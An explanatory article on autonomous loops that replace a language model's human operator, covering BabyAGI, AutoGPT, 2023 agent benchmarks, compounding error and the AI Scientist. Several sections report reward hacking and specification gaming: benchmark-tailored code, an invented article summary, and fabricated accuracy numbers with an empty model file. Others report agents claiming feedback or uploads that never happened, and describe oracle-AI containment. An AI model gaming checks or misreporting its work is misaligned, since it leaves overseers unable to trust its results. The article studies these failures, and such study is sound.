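# Autonomous loops that replace the human operator of a language model

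## What does a human operator do around a question-answering model?

An autonomous loop is a program that repeatedly sends questions to a language model, carries out the answers and reports the results back to the model, without a person in between. A language model is the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It takes in text and produces text, but it does nothing on its own, so someone has to decide what to ask, act on the answer and look at the result. In an ordinary chat, the user does this. In 2023 programmers began writing code to do these jobs, first in BabyAGI and AutoGPT, and later in systems that take machine-learning research from an idea to a finished paper.

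### A single call to the model

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes what happens in one call to a model, using OpenAI's programming assistant Codex as the example. Software translates the incoming text, the prompt, into tokens, which are whole numbers that stand for words or pieces of words. The model produces more tokens, software turns these back into readable text, and the call ends. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from the AI company Hugging Face, states that a model on its own has no memory between calls and no loop, and that it stops after answering one prompt.

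Although the model has no memory of earlier messages, a chatbot can refer back to them because the application stores the conversation and resends all of it with every new message. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tells developers that its interface is "stateless" and that the earlier replies in the transcript need not have come from Claude; a developer can make them up. The "memory" that chatbots carry from one day to the next works in much the same way. According to Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, Claude writes notes during one conversation and the application inserts them at the start of the next.

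That document cannot grow forever. The prompt and the reply together have to fit within a fixed number of tokens, a limit that developers call the model's context window. For Anthropic's current models the maximum is a million tokens, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. Anthropic's *Context windows* warns that accuracy and recall decline as the window fills. When a conversation comes near the limit, the application can ask the model for a summary and continue from that, at the risk of losing details. Few people chat long enough for the limit to matter, but it matters a good deal for a program that calls the model hundreds of times in a row.

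A question-answering model does no computation until it receives a prompt, so it can't start work on its own. It also gets no information about the results of its answers unless someone includes it in a later prompt. If a user follows a chatbot's advice and it breaks her program, nothing in the model's input shows the failure until she reports it.

### The operator's three roles

A person has a program that takes forty seconds to add up a year of sales records. To speed it up, she pastes the code into a chatbot and asks which part is slow. The chatbot returns a rewritten function. She copies it into her file and runs the program, which now finishes in twenty-five seconds, but the totals in the last column are wrong. She goes back to the chatbot and asks why the totals changed.

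The human operator chooses what to ask the model, carries out its answers and judges the results. These three roles are easy to mistake for one because she moves between them within a minute.

The operator chooses questions on two scales. On the small scale, she decides what to type next, now that the totals are off. On the large scale, she decided earlier that this program was worth speeding up, rather than buying a faster computer or dropping the report that nobody reads. A system can take over the small choice and leave the large one entirely to a person.

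To execute the model's answer, the operator copies the code, pastes it and presses a key. This is mostly clerical work, but she can also decide not to run the code. If it would delete the sales records, she has a chance to notice before anything happens.

The operator has to both observe and evaluate to give feedback. Reading a run time of twenty-five seconds off the screen is observation. To evaluate the result, she needs an idea of what the program is for, so she can tell that twenty-five seconds with wrong totals is worse than forty with right ones.

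Many people still work this way. Anthropic sorted Claude.ai conversations from November 2025 and classed 52% as "augmented", roughly meaning that the person and the model worked on the task together, and 45% as "automated", meaning that the person mostly handed the task over.

### The same steps as code

Each of the operator's steps is regular enough to write as a line of a program. In the sketch below, `model` stands for one call of the kind described above, and the notes on the right show which job a line takes over.

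```
goal    = "Make this program faster without changing its output."
history = ""
while time_left():
    prompt  = goal + history              # choose the next question
    answer  = model(prompt)               # one call: text in, text out
    output  = run(answer)                 # execute the answer
    verdict = test_and_time(output)       # give feedback
    history = history + answer + verdict  # remember, for the next call
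```

A person still sets the goal, but nobody needs to be present after that. The line that builds the prompt pastes together the goal and the record of earlier attempts, so the question is in effect always "given all this, what next?" The model now makes the small choice of what to try. The line that tests and times the program does what the operator did with her stopwatch and column of totals, provided that someone has supplied the correct totals beforehand. The last line saves everything as text to make up for the model's lack of memory.

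Working systems follow this pattern closely. "The model never runs anything on its own," according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. A developer gives the model a list of tools, which are operations such as reading a file or running a command, with a description of each. When a reply contains a request for a tool, the developer's code performs the operation and sends a new prompt containing the original messages, the reply and the result. This repeats until a reply contains no requests. For a few tools, such as web search, code on Anthropic's servers performs the operations and runs the loop, and the developer may receive only the finished answer.

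Real loops differ from the sketch, and from one another, in how they stop. The sketch runs until time is up, while Codex, as Bolin explains, stops when the model produces an ordinary message instead of a tool request. Control then returns to the user, so Codex takes the operator's place only for a stretch of work. In Bolin's example, the user complains that a new diagram lacks a bike shed, which starts another round.

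The terminology is unsettled. A *wrapper* is the code around a language model that builds its prompts, runs its commands and feeds back the results. Developers also call it a "scaffold" or "harness". Hugging Face prefers to use "scaffold" for the instructions and tool descriptions that shape the model's behaviour, and "harness" for the code that calls the model and decides when to stop, but it concedes that many products use "harness" for everything except the model. A *loop* is a wrapper in which each model output triggers the next prompt without a person in between. An *unattended run* is one in which nobody intervenes between the starting instruction and the final output. A single stretch of work by Codex can be an unattended run, but an afternoon's work is not if someone sends Codex a remark every ten minutes. Many programmers call a model and its loop an *agent*. The word properly means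 a system that chooses and takes successive actions towards a goal in the light of their results, and people disagree about whether a model in a loop qualifies.

### When code does the judging

Feedback is the hardest of the three roles to automate, because the code needs a substitute for the operator's sense of what she wanted. This is usually a *verifier*, a program that scores each attempt. It might run tests, measure an error rate or check a mathematical proof.

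*TinyMonOS* (2026), an account of an operating system written entirely by AI, shows how simple a verifier can be. Every test script ends with a single line, PASS or FAIL, and if the machine hangs and prints neither, the test counts as failed. Before there was anything to test, the coding agent set up the operating system to write all its output, including crash notices, to one text channel. The loop could then detect crashes, hangs and wrong answers by comparing that text with the expected output, much as a human operator would by reading a screen.

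The slow program, too, exists as a formal test. Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PERFOPT-Bench*, gave seven combinations of model and wrapper twelve programs that worked correctly but ran slower than they should. The score is the verified speedup:

speedup = running time of the original program ÷ running time of the new one

The original program is the *baseline*, the existing method or score against which one compares a new attempt. A program that goes from forty seconds to ten has a speedup of 4. The score counts only if the new version passes correctness tests that the model has no access to, which excludes versions that produce the wrong totals. Some of the gains were large. On one text-processing task, Claude Opus 4.7, running in a wrapper called OpenCode, achieved a verified speedup of about 23, though each such figure comes from a single run.

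In a small follow-up to this experiment, the system ended a session by writing a handover document with the goal, the edits it had tried, the measurements and the ideas still open. A fresh session then started from the altered program and that document. Cui and colleagues ran eight of these sequences on two tasks, and in all eight the second session made the program faster still, by 2% to 148%. Eight sequences are too few to tell how much of the further speedup came from the document and how much from running a second session.

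The first round of the main experiment had also produced a few implausibly large speedups. The researchers read through the most extreme cases and found that some systems had not made the program faster in general. One system had worked out how the benchmark's checking procedure ran the program, then rewritten the program to suit those conditions. This is called *reward hacking*, which means raising the measured score without achieving what the score was meant to measure.

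Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) point out in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* that some researchers reserve the term for exploits that a model learns during training, while others apply it to any exploitation of a scoring rule, whenever it happens. They prefer "specification gaming" for the behaviour of finished models, and count an action as gaming if it scores highly but the developers or users did not intend it. One of their tests gives a model a batch of small tasks, including one to summarise an article whose file is empty. The prompt mentions that the grading code checks the answers only loosely. In one recorded run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 invented a summary of the missing article.

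The same thing can happen in research tasks. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), a model had to train a classifier and report its accuracy. The model read the script that would check its submission. The script confirmed only that the report contained numbers and that a model file existed. The model then made up plausible numbers and submitted an empty file, which passed every automated check. A separate recomputation on hidden data exposed the fabrication.

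Better tests don't fully settle the matter, because whether a speedup is legitimate can depend on what the program is for. Tuning a program to one set of sales records is cheating if the aim was a generally faster program, but good engineering if the owner will only ever have those records. The running time is the same in both cases. Cui and colleagues therefore left borderline cases to experts, so a person again had to make a judgement that timing was supposed to replace. The experts could do this only because they had the *artifacts*, which are the code, logs and data that let others check a result instead of taking a reported speedup on trust.

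### The oracle

Autonomous loops also remove the person on whom an older proposal for safe AI relied. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined this proposal, an *oracle* AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) explains that an oracle is attractive because it can influence the world only through its user. However, a very intelligent system might manipulate that user through its answers. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to limit communication between the two, such as allowing only yes-or-no answers or resetting the system after every question so that it cannot manipulate someone over time. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) added a design that chooses its answer as if nobody would read it.

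A language model that answers one question and stops looks a lot like an oracle, and it resets after each call. The eight lines above undo both features by carrying the history over from call to call and letting the answer take effect on a computer before anyone has read it.

### Three questions for any autonomous system

Developers call systems "autonomous" when they take over very different amounts of the operator's work, so it helps to ask who or what chose the question, executed the answer, and judged the result. In the speedup experiment, a largely automated procedure generated the slow programs, and experts selected among them. The wrappers executed every command. Hidden tests and timing determined most results, and people decided the doubtful cases.

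## How did BabyAGI and AutoGPT hand the operator's jobs to a script?

BabyAGI and AutoGPT were among the first popular programs to put a language model in a loop. Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist, posted the first version of BabyAGI on 28 March 2023. Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a video game company, released AutoGPT (then spelled Auto-GPT) two days later. Nakajima told Fortune (2023) that he had noticed people using ChatGPT as a start-up "co-founder", asking it for business ideas, a business plan and marketing copy. He wanted GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, to run a company by itself. He found that his program was better suited to working through tasks.

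Both names now refer to software that differs from the original programs. According to the catalogue entry Ecosyste.ms' *BabyAGI*, Nakajima archived the original program. The current *BabyAGI* is an experimental framework for an agent that builds itself. AutoGPT is now a platform where users create and manage agents for complex workflows, according to Ecosyste.ms' *AutoGPT*.

### BabyAGI's task list

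Nakajima's published script has only 105 lines of working code. The user writes an objective and a first task into it, and the script keeps a list of tasks still to do. LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide*, written for a software framework that helps programmers build on language models, contains a version of the code. Without the details, it works like this:

```
tasks = [first_task]                                # from the user
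while True:
    task   = take_first(tasks)
    done   = names_of_related_past_tasks(objective)
    result = model(objective, done, task)           # call 1: execution
    store(task, result)
    tasks += model(objective, task, result, tasks)  # call 2: task creation
    tasks  = model(objective, tasks)                # call 3: prioritization
```

Each cycle makes three calls to the same language model, with a different prompt for each:

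- The execution prompt contains the objective, the names of some earlier tasks and the task at hand. Whatever the model replies counts as the result.
- The task-creation prompt contains that result, the task that led to it and the tasks still waiting. It ends with a request for new tasks that do not overlap with the waiting ones.
- The prioritization prompt contains the whole list and a request to put it in order with the objective in mind. One of its instructions is "Do not remove any tasks."

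The program's memory is a database of past results, which it searches by similarity. A separate embedding model converts each result into a list of numbers (1,536 in LangChain's version), and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Before each execution call, the program converts the objective in the same way and finds up to five results whose numbers are closest to the objective's. It then adds the names of the completed tasks that produced those results to the execution prompt, but not the results themselves.

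This showed in LangChain's sample run, whose objective was to write a weather report for San Francisco that day. The first task was to make a to-do list. The second was to gather data on the expected temperature range. The program had no access to the internet or weather data, but the model replied that it had gathered the data and that temperatures would range from 55 to 68 degrees Fahrenheit. In the third cycle, the model put the range at 60 to 70 degrees. The prompt for that cycle included the name of the earlier task, but not the first forecast. The run then reached its limit of three cycles and ended without a report.

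LangChain's *BabyAGI*, the guide to another version, says a similar example lacked concrete results because it had no tools. Programmers can add tools, such as web search, to LangChain's versions.

### Why the list grows

In the weather run, the list grew from one task to five and then to nine, because each cycle removed one task and added five. If every cycle removes one task and adds *k*, the list after *n* cycles contains

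1 + (*k* − 1)*n* tasks.

With three new tasks per cycle, the list holds 1 + 2*n* tasks after *n* cycles. After ten cycles and thirty model calls, the program has completed ten tasks and has 21 left. At this rate, it never completes more than a third of the tasks it has listed. The list gets shorter only in a cycle that adds no tasks, and the program prompts the model for new ones every cycle. In the weather run, "Publish the weather report" was fifth in line after the first cycle and ninth after the second.

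The loop has no built-in stopping condition, because none of the three prompts includes a question about whether the program has met the objective. Nakajima's script runs until someone stops it. LangChain added an optional limit on the number of cycles, and its guide to the other version also lists an empty task list as a stopping point. In the version sketched above, a program with an empty list and no limit would keep looping without calling the model.

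A badly formatted reply to the prioritization call can also delete tasks from the list, despite the instruction to keep them all. The reply should be a numbered list, and the program drops any line that lacks a full stop.

### AutoGPT's commands

AutoGPT has no task list. At each step the model picks one action from a fixed menu, the program performs it, and the model uses the result to pick the next. LangChain's *Autonomous Agents & Agent Simulations* traces this cycle of thought, action and observation to ReAct, a method that Yao and colleagues proposed in 2022. LangChain's developers suspected that planning several steps ahead, as BabyAGI does, would work better on long tasks, because they had seen loops that plan one step at a time lose track of the original objective. They described this evidence as anecdotal.

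When AutoGPT starts, the user gives it a name, a role and up to five goals, and the program builds a long prompt around them. *AutoGPT's Prompt* (2023) reproduces one such prompt from 18 April, for an agent named Entrepreneur-GPT whose role is to develop and run businesses autonomously. Its three goals are to increase its net worth, grow its Twitter account, and develop and manage several businesses.

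The rest of the prompt is the same for every user. It includes the constraint "No user assistance" and rules for self-evaluation, such as that the model should keep criticising its own behaviour and use as few steps as possible because every command has a cost. It also lists 19 commands, which the model can use to request a Google search, ask a question about a web page, read, write and delete files, write tests for a program, or run a Python file. Four of the commands manage additional "agents", which are chat conversations with GPT-3.5, a cheaper model. AutoGPT sends such an agent a prompt and gets text back, so the main model acts as the agent's operator, at least in asking the questions.

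The model must answer in a fixed format. If the user's goal were to speed up the slow sales program, a reply might look like this:

```
{
  "thoughts": {
    "text":      "I need to know which part of the program is slow.",
    "reasoning": "Changing a fast part would save very little time.",
    "plan":      "- read the file - time each part - rewrite the slowest",
    "criticism": "I have no correct totals to compare with yet.",
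    "speak":     "I will start by reading the program."
  },
  "command": {
    "name": "read_file",
    "args": { "file": "sales.py" }
  }
}
```

The program needs only the last part to carry out the step. It looks up the command's name, runs the matching function and adds the output to the history. The "thoughts" have no direct effect, but they become part of the input for later steps, so the plan and self-criticism can influence what the model does next.

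The models of the time did not always keep to the format. Abid's *Duplicate from aliabid94/AutoGPT*, a copy of the source code from that spring, contains a routine for repairing broken replies. It also has a short table that matches command names models tended to invent with the real ones, so a request for "write_file" runs "write_to_file". If a name matches nothing, the model gets an error message in the next prompt.

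### AutoGPT's memory

AutoGPT had to work within a very small context window. By default, the main loop in Abid's copy had only 4,000 tokens. (The developers advertised the program as an experiment with GPT-4, but a comment in this copy notes that the code fixes the main loop to GPT-3.5.) It divided the space as follows:

1. It reserved 1,000 tokens for the reply.
2. It searched its memory for the ten records most similar to the last nine messages. A record consists of an earlier reply, the result of the command and any comment from the user.
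3. If the standing instructions and these records came to more than 2,500 tokens, it trimmed the records.
4. It filled the remaining space with recent messages, starting with the newest. If the newest was too long to fit, it included none of them.

Unlike BabyAGI, AutoGPT retrieved the results of earlier steps as well as the actions. Its prompt also contained advice to save important information to files immediately because short-term memory was limited. Every prompt ended with a request to determine the next command. According to a comment in the code, this request came last because the memories and messages before it could distract the model from choosing a command.

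### Approval and continuous mode

By default, AutoGPT displayed each command and waited for the user's permission to run it. Users of an early version had to type "NEXT COMMAND" every time, according to the README of *Auto-GPT*, the program's introductory file. A later README lists shorter options: "y" to approve one command, "y -5" to approve five in a row, "n" to quit, or a comment for the model.

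If the user typed "y", the program ran the proposed command and stored the same stock phrase under "Human Feedback", whatever the user thought of the model's progress. If the user typed a comment instead, the program dropped the command and gave the model the comment in place of a result. The user could prevent a harmful action by withholding approval, but giving approval provided the model with no information about the quality of its work.

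In *continuous mode*, AutoGPT ran every command without asking. Users turned this mode on by starting the program with `--continuous`. The developers advised against it in the README, calling it "potentially dangerous" and warning that the program might run forever or do things the user would not have authorised. Users could interrupt the program from the keyboard or set a maximum number of steps beforehand.

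The model in AutoGPT could also end the run with the command "task_complete", a way to finish that BabyAGI lacked. The command included a reason, but the code shut the program down without checking it. As the newsletter sudoapps explained, a continuous run could therefore end when the model judged that it had reached its goal.

Even in continuous mode, the user kept some control over execution through the settings file. The default settings blocked the command for running arbitrary instructions on the computer and kept file operations inside one folder. If the model requested a blocked command, it received a refusal and an instruction not to try to get round the restriction. In effect, the user decided once, in advance, which commands to allow, while a chatbot user can decide before running each answer.

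### What the person still did

The two programs took over different parts of the operator's work. The table describes BabyAGI without added tools.

| Job | BabyAGI | AutoGPT with approval | AutoGPT in continuous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the overall goal | User | User | User |
| Choosing the next step | Model, through the task list | Model, unless the user comments | Model |
| Executing the step | Model writes text that counts as the result | Program, once the user agrees | Program |
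| Observing the result | Model's own text | Output of the command | Output of the command |
| Evaluating the result | Model | Model and, if they comment, the user | Model |
| Deciding when to stop | User | User or model | Model, unless the user interrupts or sets a limit |

BabyAGI automated the choice of questions, but without tools it did not execute any tasks. LangChain describes it as able to "pretend to execute" them. When the task was to gather temperature data, the model wrote that it had done so. The next call used that statement as the task's result and based new tasks on it, so the loop used an invented temperature in the same way as a measured one.

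AutoGPT could get information from outside the model. An error message from a Python program is evidence that something is wrong with the program, and a web page can contradict what the model wrote earlier. But many steps returned no such evidence. Saving a business plan to a file could confirm that the file existed but not that the plan was good, and consulting another agent only produced more text from a language model.

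Neither program had a verifier. AutoGPT relied instead on the "criticism" in the model's replies and on general instructions telling the model to review its own work. The sudoapps writer, who had tried AutoGPT, knew of cases in which repeated feedback improved a model's output but was unsure whether these instructions had the same effect. Entrepreneur-GPT's first goal was to increase its net worth, so even a simple measurement would have helped. But none of its 19 commands reported a bank balance, and no part of the loop compared results with the goals. Unless the model looked for evidence or the user stepped in, the only sign of progress was the model's own account.

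In both programs, the user still decided what was worth doing. BabyAGI put the user's objective into all three prompts in every cycle, and AutoGPT repeated the user's goals in every prompt. The model could divide a goal into tasks, well or badly, but neither loop had a step for replacing the goal with a better one.

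## How well did the 2023 loops work, and why did they stall?

Most early evidence about AutoGPT and BabyAGI came from demonstrations that users chose to post. Between June and December 2023, three research teams published tests of similar loops on tasks with known answers or written criteria for success. The best loop completed about half of a set of simulated household chores. On the open internet the loops mostly failed, often because they repeated an action that had already failed or treated unfinished work as done.

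### Shopping and household chores

*Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (Yang, Yue and He, 2023) tested AutoGPT-style agents in two simulated environments. WebShop is an online store with about 1.2 million products from Amazon. The agent receives an instruction, for example to buy a faux-leather storage box of a certain size below a certain price, and succeeds only if the product, attributes, options and price all match. ALFWorld is a text game set in a house, with tasks such as cleaning a bar of soap and putting it on the countertop.

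The researchers ran their tests on 50 shopping instructions and 134 household games. They compared the results with those of imitation-learning models, which are smaller models trained on demonstrations of these tasks. They also tried a change they called "additional opinions", in which the program added the imitation-learning model's preferred action to the prompt before each decision. The language model could follow or ignore this suggestion.

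| Model | WebShop | WebShop with one suggestion | ALFWorld | ALFWorld with one suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 24% | 30% | 49% | 51% |
| Claude | 14% | 24% | 8% | 9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 12% | 20% | 7% | 3% |
| Vicuna (open model) | 0% | – | 0% | – |
| Imitation learning alone | 23% | – | 31% | – |

GPT-4's lead over imitation learning in WebShop is less than one purchase out of 50, which is too small to mean much. Its lead in ALFWorld is substantial, at 65 games to 41, even though GPT-4 had fewer steps per game. Vicuna scored nothing in WebShop because it could not produce commands in the required format.

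The suggestions helped every model in WebShop. Five at a time brought GPT-4 to 32%, only four more correct purchases than without any. In ALFWorld, GPT-3.5 fell from ten successful games to four. The imitation-learning model often got stuck there and kept suggesting the same action. In one game, GPT-3.5 had already looked at shelf 2 when it received the suggestion to go there. It went back, and wrote in the "criticism" part of its reply that it should have been more thorough the first time. When run without the suggestion, it moved on to shelf 3.

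Many of the failures in WebShop were wrong purchases. With GPT-3.5, the agent bought something in 43 of the 50 tasks and got 6 right. With GPT-4, it bought something in 34 and got 12 right.

### Questions that people find easy

Both environments offer the agent a small set of actions, while *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) tested AutoGPT on the open web and on files such as spreadsheets and images. One of its authors worked at AutoGPT. The benchmark's 466 questions are simple in concept but tedious to answer, and each has one short correct answer. An example from the easiest level is how many patients enrolled in a certain acne trial, according to a US government website. The person who wrote up the solution needed eight steps and eight minutes.

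| | Level 1 (146 questions) | Level 2 (245) | Level 3 (75) | Minutes per question, levels 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% | 0.2 and 0.2 |
| AutoGPT with GPT-4 | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.6 and 11.7 |
| GPT-4 with tools chosen by a person | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% | 0.7 and 0.5 |
| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% | 6.8 and 10.5 |

AutoGPT answered only one Level 2 question correctly. Its score over all three levels works out at just under 5%, compared with about 4% for GPT-4 alone, and it took at least forty times as long. On Level 1, AutoGPT scored higher than plain GPT-4 in Mialon and colleagues' own figures, although they write that even there it was disappointing compared with GPT-4.

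The third row shows that when a person picked the tools for each question, GPT-4 did about twice as well on Level 1 as AutoGPT, which picked its own. The comparison is imperfect because the tools differed and the researchers suspected that AutoGPT's prompt and settings held it back. Still, GPT-4 could evidently answer more of these questions than it did when AutoGPT ran it. Scores have risen a great deal since then, and the best agent in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) answered 65% of GAIA's public questions.

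### Twelve realistic tasks

In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) studied whether agents could acquire money and computers and copy themselves without help. They worked at ARC Evals, now METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. They built four agents from GPT-4 and Claude, using wrappers with the same basic cycle as AutoGPT, and gave each twelve tasks.

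The agents succeeded in 9 of the 48 runs. All nine successes were on four of the simplest tasks: finding a password in a file system, making a phone call through an online service, listing the BBC's most-read articles and looking up a vote count on Wikipedia. No agent managed to set up a usable Bitcoin wallet or count the dogs in a picture.

A person supervised these runs, checking actions that would affect the outside world, rewriting the model's refusals so that the run could continue, and judging the outcome. Overseers also stepped in when the researchers' tools malfunctioned. In one run, a person scrolled a web page so that the agent's typing would work, though the agent still did not complete the task. Otherwise the agents worked almost entirely on their own.

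Some of the failures were odd. One agent, looking for the number of valid votes in Austria's 2022 presidential election, did not scroll far enough down the page, so it decided to wait for the results to come out. Another, which had to count dogs, set out to train its own image-recognition model and invented a dataset for it. A third had working credentials for the phone service but concluded that they were invalid.

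### Why the loops stalled

The report's most detailed example shows how one early mistake can undermine the rest of a run. The task was to obtain a student's Harvard login through a fake email. (The student had consented, and the researchers intercepted all email.) The main agent handed the background research to a second agent but didn't mention that the student was at Harvard. The second agent researched someone else with the same name, so the main agent wrote an email full of details about the wrong person. The run went on for more than a hundred actions. Many of the later steps were reasonable given the earlier ones, but nothing in the loop prompted the main agent to check whether it had the right person.

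The missing word "Harvard" is also a case of lost context. In this wrapper, a new agent saw only the message it received and none of the first agent's history. Kinniment and colleagues found that such messages often omitted crucial information, including passwords. Their simplest wrapper instead dropped the oldest actions when the context window was full. A Tom's Hardware reporter saw a similar problem in spring 2023 when he asked BabyAGI for five Windows tutorials. It kept listing five, writing the first, and then replacing the whole list, sometimes starting the new one with a topic it had already covered. He had to stop it by hand. BabyAGI's execution prompt contained the names of some earlier tasks but not their results, so the repetition is not surprising.

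Vague subtasks also caused trouble. BabyAGI's default objective was to solve world hunger, and when the reporter ran it, it produced tasks such as working with governments and setting up food banks. The program could not carry out any of these, and no result would have shown that one was finished. *Auto-GPT Unmasked* (Xiao, 2023) compares AutoGPT's commands to a very small programming language. The model has to break a goal down until each piece matches a command. Xiao thought that GPT-4 was not good enough at this and that the language had too few commands. A human operator can also fill gaps in the goal. When the reporter asked AutoGPT for a website for an invented company, it made up a team of experienced developers, whereas a human designer would have asked him for details.

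The fourth cause was that feedback came from the same model that had made the mistake. While writing a tutorial, AutoGPT proposed to test it on a group of users. The reporter approved, and about ten seconds later the model wrote that it had refined the text based on the users' feedback. There were no users, and the text had barely changed. In another session it listed an upload to a web server as a success, although it had no login for any server and, as far as the reporter knew, no command for uploading.

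Some versions of AutoGPT used a separate call to criticize a proposed action. According to Chen's *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, this call essentially prompted the model to say whether the action was good or bad, and why. A second call can catch a slip in reasoning, but it adds no new evidence if the critic is given only the text that misled the model. In Chen's example, an agent planning a birthday party tried to open a nonexistent file of the daughter's preferences. The file system could expose that error immediately, but a critic given only the text would have had to guess whether the file existed.

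AutoGPT's developers came to a similar view. In a September 2023 note on GitHub, they wrote that agents commonly failed to recognise that an action had not worked and carried on as if it had. Specific feedback from outside did help. Kinniment and colleagues saw their agents recover from some mistakes, especially after informative error messages. A bare refusal was less useful. Chen describes agents that received "403: Unauthorized" from Twitter and did not work out that they needed to log in.

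### Repetition and its cost

For one of the four agents in the ARC Evals test, more than half of the failed tasks ended in a repetitive loop. These programs are prone to such loops because a failed command adds little to the history in the prompt, so the next prompt closely resembles the last one. The researchers had also set the model's "temperature", which controls the randomness of its output, to zero. Without randomness, a model tends to give the same answer to nearly the same prompt. The researchers noted that small changes to the temperature or the wrapper might break the loops.

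Every repetition cost money. Xiao estimated the price of a run with GPT-4 on the assumption that each step filled the model's window of 8,000 tokens:

- 6,400 tokens of prompt at $0.03 per thousand: $0.192
- 1,600 tokens of reply at $0.06 per thousand: $0.096
- total per step: $0.288
- total for a small task of 50 steps: $14.40

This is a high estimate, since many prompts are shorter. With the 4,000-token limit in the copy of AutoGPT described earlier, the figure would be roughly half. But users pay for an attempt whether or not it succeeds, and Xiao cites users whose programs were still repeating themselves without making progress after a whole night. Analytics India Magazine quotes one user who wasted $10 on a trial.

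### The arithmetic of compounding error

Even a fairly reliable model can fail at long tasks. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and the task succeeds only if all *n* steps do, then the chance of success is

*p* × *p* × … × *p* = *pⁿ*.

If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of overall success falls to one half after ln(0.5) ÷ ln(*p*) steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives the general formula for any target success rate.

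| Reliability per step | 20 steps | 50 steps | Steps until success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 8% | about 14 |
| 99% | 82% | 60% | about 69 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 95% | about 693 |

A model that is right 95% of the time at each step fails twelve times out of thirteen in a loop of 50 steps, even though it seems good in a chat, where the user sees each answer. At Xiao's price, each success would cost nearly $190, and someone would still have to find out which run had succeeded. Improving the model from 95% to 99% makes the feasible task about five times longer, though the gain looks small on a test of single steps.

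### Where the formula misleads

The formula assumes that any single error ruins the task. A programmer who mistypes a command gets an error message and types it again. Suppose a loop makes an error in 5% of its steps but notices and repairs four out of five before they do harm. Only 1% of steps then leave a lasting error, and a task of 50 steps succeeds 60% of the time instead of 8%. In general, if *r* is the share of errors that the loop repairs, the chance of success becomes

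(1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*))*ⁿ*.

The value of *r* depends on both the feedback and the model. It can be high when tests catch wrong totals. When the only check is the model's own opinion of its work, *r* may be close to zero, and a bad correction can break something that was right. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a METR study, compared failed runs by GPT-4 and a newer model and found the newer one much more likely to adapt after a mistake than to repeat it.

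The formula also assumes that every step is equally reliable. Sinha and colleagues tested this by giving models a list of numbers and explicit instructions for keeping a running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best model in the main experiment fell below 50% accuracy on the whole task within 15 turns. When the researchers inserted more mistakes into the record of earlier answers, the models made more mistakes later. A loop that pastes its history into every prompt may therefore carry errors forward and make new ones more frequent. Models that reason in writing before they answer largely avoided this effect, but the 2023 loops did not have such models.

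Measurements of longer tasks are mixed. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that a curve of the form *pⁿ* fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In most of the others, success stayed high up to a certain length and then collapsed. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord argued that METR's results could be explained by a constant risk of failure for each minute a human would need for the task. This suggested that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes. In 2026 he concluded instead that the risk probably falls as a task goes on.

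*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that success rates alone can't show whether an agent's reliability changes during a task. If half of all tasks are easy, with 99% reliability per step, and half are hard, with 90%, the average at the first step is 94.5%. After 20 steps most of the hard tasks have failed, so the average among the surviving runs is about 98%. The agent seems to have become more reliable, though its reliability on each task never changed. Zhao suggests comparing the same task at two lengths. In four experiments with two open models, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the first steps, which were the same in both versions.

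## How does the AI Scientist get from an idea to a finished paper?

The AI Scientist follows a procedure that its developers set in advance, whereas AutoGPT left the model to work out how to reach a goal. Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, built the AI Scientist with researchers at Oxford, the University of British Columbia and the Vector Institute. The goal is always a machine-learning paper, and the system always goes through the same stages: it generates an idea, runs experiments, writes up the results and reviews the paper. Each call to a language model therefore has a fairly narrow job, and between calls ordinary code can check, for example, whether a program ran.

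*The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) described the first version of the system. A second version followed in April 2025, and *Nature* published an account of both in March 2026.

### The template

Version 1 starts from a template, a folder of working code that people have prepared. It contains a small program that trains a well-known kind of model and measures the result, a script for drawing graphs, and an empty conference paper with section headings. The developers tested three templates, which covered diffusion models, small language models, and "grokking", in which a network suddenly begins to generalise long after it has memorised its training data.

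The templates set the topic, data, baseline and main measurements before the loop starts, which covers much of the operator's work.

A diffusion model generates data by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at a time. The tiny models in the template learn to scatter points on a plane in the shape of a circle, a line, two crescents or a dinosaur, and training takes about 37 seconds per shape. The program then estimates the KL divergence, which measures how far the distribution of generated points is from that of the real ones. Zero would be a perfect match.

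Lu and colleagues published the idea, code, text and review of one paper from this template, "Adaptive Dual-Scale Denoising", along with their own comments. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the paper.

### Generating an idea

The prompt for a new idea contains the template's code and all the ideas so far. The model replies with a title, an experimental plan and scores from 1 to 10 for how interesting, feasible and novel the idea is. It has three rounds to revise.

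The model then checks whether the idea is novel. It can search Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, for up to ten rounds, and each search returns the ten best matches with their abstracts. The program discards the idea if the model decides that it overlaps too much with an existing paper.

The dual-scale idea came from the sixth round of idea generation. The model proposed splitting the denoising network into two branches, one for the overall shape and one for local detail, and letting the balance between them change as the noise disappears. The plan covered the code to change, the comparison with the baseline and the graphs to draw. The model rated the idea 9 for interest and 8 for both feasibility and novelty, and judged it novel after searching the literature.

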